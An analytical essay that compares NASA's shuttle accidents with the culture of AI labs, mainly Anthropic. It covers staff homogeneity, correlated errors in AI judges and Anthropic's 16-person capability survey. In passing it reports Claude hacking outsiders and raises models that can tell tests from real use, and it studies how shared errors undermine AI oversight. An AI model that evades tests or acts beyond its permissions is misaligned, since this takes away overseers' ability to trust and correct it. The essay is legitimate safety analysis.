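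The prediction depends on whether a member is loyal to the lab itself or to the goal of safe AI. It also depends on how much of the lab's work an objection calls into question, which isn't always obvious. "This test can't catch a model that can distinguish tests from real use" is an objection to a method, but if every release has relied on the test, accepting the objection also means admitting that the lab's past assurances were unfounded.

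No study seems to have directly tested whether loyalty has these opposite effects. Packer and Chasteen varied whether people thought about harm to the group or to themselves, but not whether they objected to the group's methods or its purpose. Participants in the groupthink experiments worked on a task for an afternoon and had not built careers on its premises.

A proper test would measure how strongly people identify with a real organisation, then show each person one flaw, either in the organisation's methods or in an assumption its mission depends on. The evidence for both flaws would have to be equally strong and the harm equally serious, since people may stay quiet about an assumption because it is harder to disprove. Researchers would then record who raised the flaw with someone able to act on it. Suppose strong identifiers were more likely than weak ones to raise a flaw in methods,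 and that this gap was 20 percentage points smaller for assumptions. Detecting that 20-point difference with 80% probability would take nearly 800 people, split evenly between strong and weak identifiers and between the two flaws.

Until someone runs such a test, we can't conclude that lab staff who freely report bugs, scoring errors and failed experiments would also challenge the assumptions behind a release.

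## NASA's two shuttle accidents

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Before both accidents, engineers raised concerns about the danger that later destroyed the shuttle, and managers decided it was safe to carry on. Investigators took testimony on who had known what and who had objected, so these cases are unusually good for checking whether cohesion was to blame.

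### The damage before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. A company called Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The second ring was a backup, and hot gas that got past both could destroy the shuttle.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced the problem back to a 1977 test. Engineers had expected the joint to tighten under pressure, but it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos of objection for his branch chief to sign. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

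In 1982 Marshall officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. Many managers still believed it was reliable, and five weeks after the accident problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings, but on the second flight, in 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. Thiokol and NASA responded by working out how much damage a ring could take. By 1984 they had calculated that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that it would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Flights continued on a margin of about 5%, though a later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then, on a shuttle launched in April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. It was in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, where the predicted maximum loss was 0.070 inches. The backup ring held but was also damaged.

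Marshall responded with a "launch constraint", which required someone to resolve or justify the problem before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches didn't know it existed.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure between segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were delaying the work. In December a task force member recommended closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. He later told the commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before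 Challenger's launch. Mulloy called this a clerical error.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past them than on any other flight. Boisjoly feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap in time. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

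The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony:

1. **8:45 p.m., Eastern time.** Thiokol's engineers present their charts by telephone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommends not launching below 53°F.
2. **NASA objects.** George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, says he is "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argues that the data don't support the recommendation. By his own account, he may also have complained that a new temperature limit could delay the launch until April.
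3. **10:30 p.m.** Thiokol asks for five minutes to talk privately and takes about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argue against launching until they see that they aren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, tells Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then make the decision without the engineers.
4. **11:00 p.m.** Thiokol recommends launching. A NASA manager asks if anyone on the line disagrees, and nobody speaks.
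5. **After the call.** Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, goes on arguing for a delay. The NASA managers tell him that it isn't his concern.

Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it, because the rings had never flown in such cold. An AI lab would repeat this reversal if it made doubters prove a model dangerous to stop its release. They may not be able to, because their concern may be that the tests can't settle the question.

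Nobody told the two senior officials in charge of the launch, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, about the argument. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F, and a joint in the right-hand booster failed.

Everyone on the call before the Challenger launch could have had better evidence about temperature. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage.

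| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged rings between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is less than half of 1%. (The boosters from one of the twenty warmer flights sank, so nobody could inspect them.) The table doesn't show what would happen at 31°F, but Boisjoly could have used it to answer NASA when it asked him to quantify his concern, which he said he couldn't do. Nobody on either side of the argument had made this comparison, though it takes only a few minutes with a pencil.

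### Groupthink or ordinary work

Parts of that evening look like groupthink. Mason pressured a wavering member, the group treated silence as consent, and Marshall's managers kept the objections from their superiors, much as Janis's "mindguards" would. Twenty-four flights without a loss could also have made people feel invulnerable.

The 34 people on the call were hardly a close group. They were in three places, worked for either Thiokol or its customer, NASA, and had disagreed openly for about two hours. Boisjoly did not keep quiet about his doubts to preserve harmony. He testified that he had had his say, that managers were entitled to decide, and that there was no point in going on. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Both accounts point to authority and commercial incentives.

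The sociologist Diane Vaughan asks how damaged rings had come to seem acceptable years before that call. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and again in a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, Brown and La Porte, 2006), she attributes this to a process she calls the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers find damage that the design doesn't allow. They analyse it, calculate a safety margin and conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it. This decision becomes the precedent for judging the next case, which may be slightly worse.

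No single step looks reckless, because the warnings were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one without. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. For example, Thiokol attributed the damage at 53°F partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed routine. Almost every flight also produced anomalies in other parts of the shuttle. People who had completed every required review believed they had done all they could.

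The testimony shows that the people who objected in January had earlier accepted the damage themselves. This supports Vaughan on an important point, which a story about brave engineers and reckless managers leaves out. Boisjoly described one set of bench results as his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in conditions the shuttle had already met. McDonald had written to NASA in December asking it to close the problem.

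Safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If a flaw destroys one flight in 25 on average, the first 24 flights still have a 38% chance of all surviving. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. An AI lab could reason the same way if it accepted odd behaviour in one model, saw no harm after release, and used that model as the standard for the next.

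Vaughan's second idea, *structural secrecy*, is that the way an organisation is divided up can hide a problem's seriousness from the people who could intervene, even when nobody conceals it. In February 1985 Marshall managers saw an 18-page briefing on the rings that named cold as a concern. The version for NASA's top-level review was one page long and didn't mention temperature. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had also cut its reporting rules in 1983, so projects such as Marshall's no longer had to tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston about most safety problems.

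Normalisation explains the years of flying with damaged O-rings better than it explains the night before Challenger's launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had recognised that the cold would take the rings outside the range they had learned to accept, and they had recommended against launching. Four Thiokol managers reversed that recommendation under pressure from NASA, the company's customer.

### Columbia and the foam

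As Columbia climbed into orbit in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank, hit a wing and damaged its heat protection. Sixteen days later the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. But NASA had always expected launches and flights to damage some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and before the first shuttle flew it had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on that flight in 1981, NASA classed the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan notes that worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings but not about the foam. Before 2003, the lack of any apparent reason to dissent seems to have been a problem more than managers ignoring dissent.

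After foam struck Columbia's wing, video of the strike circulated throughout NASA, and engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Getting them would have meant turning the shuttle, which would have prolonged the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. The head of the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, already believed that foam was not a safety risk. Managers rejected the requests because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. The managers also wanted proof that the strike was dangerous, which was hard to provide without images. The engineers raised their concerns up to a certain level of management, then stopped speaking up.

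Managers did not hold themselves to the same standard. According to Vaughan, they based their view of the risk on one influential person's opinion, not on hard data. The engineers' analysis also had a weakness, because the Boeing staff who used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage did not know the model's limitations.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that safety staff had stayed silent and that the organisation had stifled professional disagreement. The engineers studying the foam strike had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct contact with the Mission Management Team. The board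 considered this lack of contact the main reason communication about the debris was so poor.

The board's report closely matches Vaughan's account of Challenger, but it is not independent confirmation, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents.

### How much of this was cohesion

Homogeneity is the strongest candidate explanation for why the errors were missed. Before both accidents, people at every level believed the damage was tolerable, and before Challenger they also shared a way of looking at the data that hid the effect of cold. But people can share such views without being close-knit. Ray and other Marshall engineers had argued with Thiokol for years about how far the joint opened, and a test meant to settle the matter was still unfinished when Challenger flew. Both sides still overlooked the comparison that would have shown the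 effect of cold. Outsiders on the commission did find it, although they already knew which part had failed.

Most of the evidence on density suggests there were too few links, not too many. Ray's memos went unanswered, senior officials never heard about the launch constraint, and the commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The chief engineer at NASA's headquarters had a staff of 20 to oversee safety and quality. One of them spent a quarter of his or her time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. After the accident, Challenger's launch director testified that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known about Thiokol's 53°F limit. Hindsight may have influenced his answer, but he had not been told about the limit before the launch.

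Identification is harder to judge because nobody measured it. The commission was troubled that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. Loyalty to Marshall over the shuttle programme would explain this, but so would concern for their careers. Vaughan also describes a "can-do" attitude across NASA, which probably made it harder to say that a launch should wait.

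Authority most directly explains the last decision in each case, because engineers objected and managers overruled them or declined to act. Incentives explain it almost as well. Thiokol's contract was worth an estimated $800 million when NASA awarded it, and before both accidents managers worried about future launches. Vaughan traces that worry to the White House and Congress, which gave NASA ambitious goals and too little money. Deliberate secrecy seems to have mattered too, but less. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, confirmed that he had decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to the next level. Aldrich thought that Marshall's managers hadn't considered the concerns serious enough to pass on.

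### The Navy's rules and NASA's repairs

Close-knit organisations can also handle dangerous technology well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme and with SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme begun after the Thresher sank in 1963. Both Navy programmes have specialised staff with a strong common culture, but the people who set technical requirements and decide when to waive them are independent of the managers responsible for schedule and cost. Mulloy, by contrast, was responsible for both the booster's schedule and its safety, and he could waive a constraint he had imposed himself.

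The Navy's reactor programme also expects its leaders to seek out minority opinions. If nobody offers one, management has to examine the decision critically itself. On the eve of Challenger's launch, a manager asked for disagreement and considered the matter settled when nobody spoke, whereas under the Navy's practice the silence would have been a reason to ask more questions.

The comparison shows that cohesion alone doesn't make an organisation miss its errors. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's rules prevent accidents, because the board picked organisations already known for managing risk well. Other organisations may have had similar rules and failed. The shuttle was also still an experimental vehicle that met new conditions on every flight, so its engineers had less settled knowledge to enforce.

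The board recommended that NASA create an *independent technical authority*, a body with complete control over technical requirements and waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In 1986 the commission had proposed a similar body, a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them at NASA's centres. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990. The board noted that in 2002 a task force found NASA still had no truly independent safety body that could halt a mission.

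NASA's safety reforms after Columbia also began badly. Vaughan recounts that NASA heard a new safety centre was coming and started designing one before the board had published its report. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center could review recurring problems but was not the independent authority the board wanted. NASA then began work on a second body, which some insiders resisted because it didn't fit their ideas about who should be accountable.

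On 16 December 2003, NASA invited contractors to bid for a three-year project to change its culture. Proposals were due on 6 January, though NASA later allowed ten more days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for a review of whether the shuttle could fly again. Vaughan saw these deadlines as a sign of the same production pressure that the board had criticised. Only 40% of staff initially answered the contractor's survey. The plans that followed concentrated on training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up, but did not change the schedule or the balance of power between managers and engineers.

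Warwick reported that NASA had to carry out 15 of the board's 29 recommendations before flying again. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of those 15, according to BTW Media. Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, and on the first flight a large piece of foam broke away from a different part of the tank.

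## How alike and how closely connected AI lab staff are

The staff of an AI lab look like a close group from outside, unlike the people on the call before Challenger's launch. But a close-knit culture can explain a lab's errors only if the lab has one, and most of the public evidence on whether labs do is about one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Hiring people who already agree

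Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

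Former Anthropic employees told the *Washington Post* that recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager texted one candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The *Post* spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the company for the November 2026 story, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. One sample question, which Meyer's *Mission as Management* repeats from a *Time* profile, was whether the candidate would accept losing the value of their shares if Anthropic held back models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe.

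That question selects for something useful. People who mean it when they say yes should be harder to sway with money, which is one of the main rival explanations for a missed error. (Candidates can also guess which answer the interviewer wants.)

According to the *Post*, staff treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. None of these is a safety assumption, and two researchers could accept all three yet disagree about whether a particular test would expose a deceptive model. The reporting is good evidence that staff think alike about the company's purpose and strategy, but it offers little evidence about their methods, where a shared blind spot would most directly damage a safety review.

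Some of the similarity among lab staff comes from outside the company. Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and human extinction have merged into one community. Its web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions attract newcomers and produce much of what members regard as knowledge. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith describes a typical move within this community, from almost seven years at a foundation that funds AI safety research to a job at Anthropic helping design Claude's character.

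An outside evaluator that recruits from this community could therefore be financially independent of a lab and still miss what the lab misses.

People disagree about how far this still holds. In the comments on a Transformer article about the field's insularity, a reader who runs an AI safety programme complained that researchers spend too little time checking their assumptions. Others thought the criticism was out of date, since training programmes now recruit widely and people do the work in universities, government institutes and start-ups as well as labs. These comments are weak evidence, but the field has clearly grown well beyond its original circle.

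### From forty people to five thousand

Anthropic's staff can't be as dense a network as they once were, whatever the company's culture is like. When Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, about forty people worked in its San Francisco office. If each talked regularly with 30 colleagues, 77% of all possible pairs were in regular contact. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan. If each still talks regularly with 30 colleagues, the share is about 0.6%.

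It has also grown very fast. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the company had 2,500 people. If both figures are right, at least half of the staff in November had joined in the previous nine months. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Amodei seems to have had a similar worry. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026), which is much milder than its headline, reported his concern that new hires weren't there for the mission.

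Amodei told Patel that he spends a third, perhaps 40%, of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the whole company for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, then answers questions. Staff call these talks "Dario Vision Quests", a name he tried to resist. He also posts often on Slack.

These talks can make 5,000 people think alike even if few of them speak to each other. In Bala and Goyal's Royal Family example, everyone watched the same five people, which was enough to mislead the whole population. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei mostly offers judgements rather than results, which the Royal Family supplied.

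Information also flows the other way. Amodei says he responds to questions and concerns that staff raise in internal surveys. Digital Today reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's head of growth said he encourages employees to "argue with Dario". Each employee also has a personal Slack channel, called a notebook, that colleagues can read, so someone in sales can see what a researcher is puzzling over. In the murder-mystery experiment, groups with a central member were better at giving up a wrong answer as long as the links ran both ways. Surveys, arguments and notebooks ought to help Anthropic do the same if staff use them freely.

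How much internal debates help may depend on what people argue about. Amodei told Patel that at Anthropic "everyone is on the same page about the mission", and that they debate how best to accomplish it. In a situation like this, loyalty might encourage staff to object to a plan but discourage them from objecting to its premise.

Amodei's public reply to Nathan Calvin in October 2026 followed the same lines. Calvin had listed nine decisions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. One was a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and agreed that the company could have handled this letter and two other matters better. But he defended the strategy behind the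 rest, that a lab has to be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry. He may be right, and a chief executive shouldn't concede every point. Still, the exchange shows that a leader can invite criticism without reconsidering the premise behind the decisions being criticized.

Vendrov also describes today's Anthropic as having "many silos and secrets". The habit predates the company. While Amodei was at OpenAI, which then encouraged staff to share their research, he made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in *The Information*. He was reasonably worried about dangerous information getting out. But the result could be a staff who share a worldview and can't see each other's data, which has the drawbacks of homogeneity without the main benefit of density.

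### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Amodei told Patel that infighting at some other AI companies had worsened as they grew. He did not name the companies, and he competes with them.

Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the staff grew from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 while he was there. Almost all communication ran through Slack, but the company was secretive and restricted access to some workspaces. Ideas tended to come from individual researchers and engineers instead of a central plan, and the company had three or four prototypes of the same coding tool before choosing one to release. This duplication is wasteful, but it is also the kind of transient diversity Zollman recommends. However, the tool was a product whose flaws users would soon report.

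OpenAI has never had a single culture for long. Amodei's private team worked inside a company that encouraged openness, and several of the team's members later left together. For some purposes, the close-knit group that matters may be a team of twenty rather than the whole lab. There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind. Without comparable accounts from insiders, the three labs can't be reliably ranked by cohesion.

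### Two people who doubted

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023, when Vendrov held a junior job. He says the memoir isn't a description of what Anthropic is like. He wrote down very little at the time, gives only the gist of conversations, and has changed some personal details. Emotional moments are overrepresented, partly because they are easier to remember and partly because he can describe them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

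By November 2022 he doubted Anthropic's approach to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The company was training helpful and honest assistants, and he couldn't see how the method would keep working as models became more capable. But he thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he was too fond of his own grand theories. He suppressed his doubts. In December he still felt the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he writes, "I can't win any of the arguments." He decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

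The leaders in this story listen to him, and nobody bullies him or hides anything from the boss. His doubts still change nothing, because he is the newest person there and has to win the argument. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position when they had to prove that the shuttle wasn't ready. A junior employee who suspects that a research programme won't scale can hardly run the experiment that would settle the question, while his colleagues have years of practice defending the programme.

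He may also have lost the arguments because he was wrong. A group that reasons well and a group that shares a blind spot can both persuade a newcomer, and readers can't tell from the memoir which kind this was. The memoir describes no safety error that anyone missed.

Two smaller episodes better show how alternative ideas fare. Someone says at lunch that they are all there because they worry about human extinction. A teammate answers that some of them just think the technology is cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changes. The staff didn't all have the same motive, but saying so made people uncomfortable. Later Vendrov tells his manager that he isn't getting to work on the projects he believes in, and the manager advises him to work longer hours so that he can do those too. Under that arrangement, the lab explores unpopular ideas only as far as the people who hold them have time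 outside their regular work.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of competitors. The company justifies building frontier models largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead. That justification weakens as its rivals look better, and staff who think of themselves as altruists then have to consider that their work may be doing harm.

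He includes himself in this, writing that even while he was questioning the company's impact, he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". He found that biases are especially hard to see when the intelligent, well-meaning people around you share them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* story, he had called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. So he had noticed that his colleagues thought alike, but not which of his own beliefs this was reinforcing.

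Zarkesh's account is the clearest example from any lab of identification affecting what a person notices, as distinct from what he is willing to say. Its obvious weakness is that he spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, which may have corrected his biases or given him new ones. Someone who has just quit a very well-paid job also has reasons to conclude that he was right to leave. The belief he came to doubt, about competitors' intentions, affects how fast Anthropic decides to move but doesn't directly affect whether a given test works. He also praises the company's alignment research and its decisions to embed outside evaluators and delay its next large training run, so he is far from simply hostile.

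### Who leaves and who stays

"Not many people leave Anthropic", Zarkesh writes. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. High retention may be a sign of a healthy workplace, but these figures don't show who left.

As an invented example, suppose a lab has 100 staff, 20 of whom doubt its approach to safety. Each year 30% of the doubters and 5% of everyone else leave. After three years about 7 doubters and 69 others remain, so the doubters' share has fallen from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind or told a colleague to be quiet. After two years, the lab would still have 82% of its original staff, slightly above SignalFire's figure for Anthropic.

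This process, called selection by exit, can make a group's members more alike even if its hiring is completely open. Hiring also matters, and it matters more in a fast-growing company. The table uses the same invented leaving rates and varies only who joins.

| What the lab does | Doubters after three years |
|---|---|
| Hires nobody | 9% |
| Replaces leavers, and 20% of new hires are doubters | 11% |
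| Doubles in size every year, and 20% of new hires are doubters | 17% |
| Doubles in size every year, and 5% of new hires are doubters | 5% |

When a lab doubles in size every year, departures barely affect its range of opinion as long as doubters keep joining. If its interviews screen doubters out, it ends up more uniform than a lab that hires nobody. Anthropic's culture interview could therefore influence the range of opinion there more than all the resignations that make the news. The growth that has strained Anthropic's culture may also be bringing in disagreement, though a new hire who came for the money won't necessarily question a safety test.

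How often doubters leave is unknown, and there are too few known cases to estimate it. The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that he wrote a post saying neither company was acting responsibly, and that it drew 159 million views. Another safety researcher had quit in February to study poetry.

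Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's post and largely agreed with it. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reply was dissent of a sort, but he kept his job, and he had been saying similar things since at least 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff can't admit bad news.

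Hubinger and Coxon are both very worried about AI, but Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon had lost confidence in the company and left. If that pattern is general, departures would leave a lab with many people who think the technology is dangerous but few who think the lab shouldn't be building it. Counting the staff who are pessimistic about AI would not reveal this change.

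Leaving can inform the people who stay, but the leaver loses control of the message. Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, according to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Legal agreements can stop the message altogether. In 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were extremely restrictive, a row described in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

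In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who leave in response will deprive the labs of skilled staff and may, like Coxon, start a public argument that they could not have started from inside. But they will no longer be there to raise doubts in release meetings. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone in those meetings was listening to them. Vendrov's evidence suggests that a lab can listen closely to doubts without being persuaded.

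Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded staff when they left, and Anthropic began with people who agreed about why they had gone. Dismissals can also narrow the range of views on a staff, whatever the reasons for them, which is one cause for concern about OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026. Surveys of current employees, including Anthropic's survey of sixteen, can't capture the views of former employees.

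### Colleagues that are all the same model

A growing share of the work in a lab no longer involves a human colleague. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* that Fiona Fung, an engineering leader there, has said some employees felt lonely working with the company's coding tool.

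When engineers ask Claude instead of a colleague, staff become less closely connected to one another. But if everyone asks Claude, they are all connected through it. Two teams that never speak could make the same mistake because Claude gave them both the same plausible answer.

Different models also make the same mistakes more often than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares test results for hundreds of models and reports substantial agreement in their wrong answers, especially among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed any connection between them.

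A majority vote doesn't correct errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So on about 14% of the questions, at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. This may be partly because some questions are misleading, in which case human lawyers might choose the same wrong options.

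Papers on AI judges, which score the output of other models, raise the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites one with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows what such a ratio implies. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than three.

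AI judges may also prefer work that resembles their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for how capable those models were. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

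Most of this research uses multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from reviewing code or a safety test. An AI reviewer has no friendships or company shares to protect, so it may report flaws that a person would keep quiet about. But a lab that has Claude check work Claude wrote should expect the writer and reviewer to miss many of the same flaws, and using a rival company's model as the reviewer may reduce this overlap less than the lab assumes. The lab could measure the overlap by planting flaws in its code and safety tests and recording which ones the writing model, the reviewing model and the human reviewers all miss.

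## Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff and what outside reviewers found

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) says that a model that automated research could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and could cause a catastrophe if it also had dangerous goals. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in AI or other key fields, and rated the risk "very low".

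Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used, so they could no longer settle the question. One test involved making low-level code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, according to the AI education company SmarterX. Anthropic therefore based its claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

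### Eleven answers and five others

Most public details of the survey come from METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models and reviews labs' safety claims.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Eleven people chose it, and the other five chose a different answer.

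Anthropic then messaged those five directly. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, it wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with each release, but anyone who read only the sentence in the risk report would have thought the sixteen had agreed from the start.

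One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its summary of the original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not say.

In the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, reacted with "Yikes" to the idea of going ahead based on a staff survey. Mowshowitz also judged that every other lab's system was worse.

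### METR's objections

METR considered the answer options a significant problem. A respondent who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked "unlikely", so even sixteen such answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

It also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. A similar error would lead staff to overrate a model.

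The survey's wording could have had the opposite effect. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards than Opus 4.6 had, and its first line described respondents' answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that tier. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. Nobody measured either bias, so the answers can't be corrected for them.

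METR also rated the follow-up a minor issue, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

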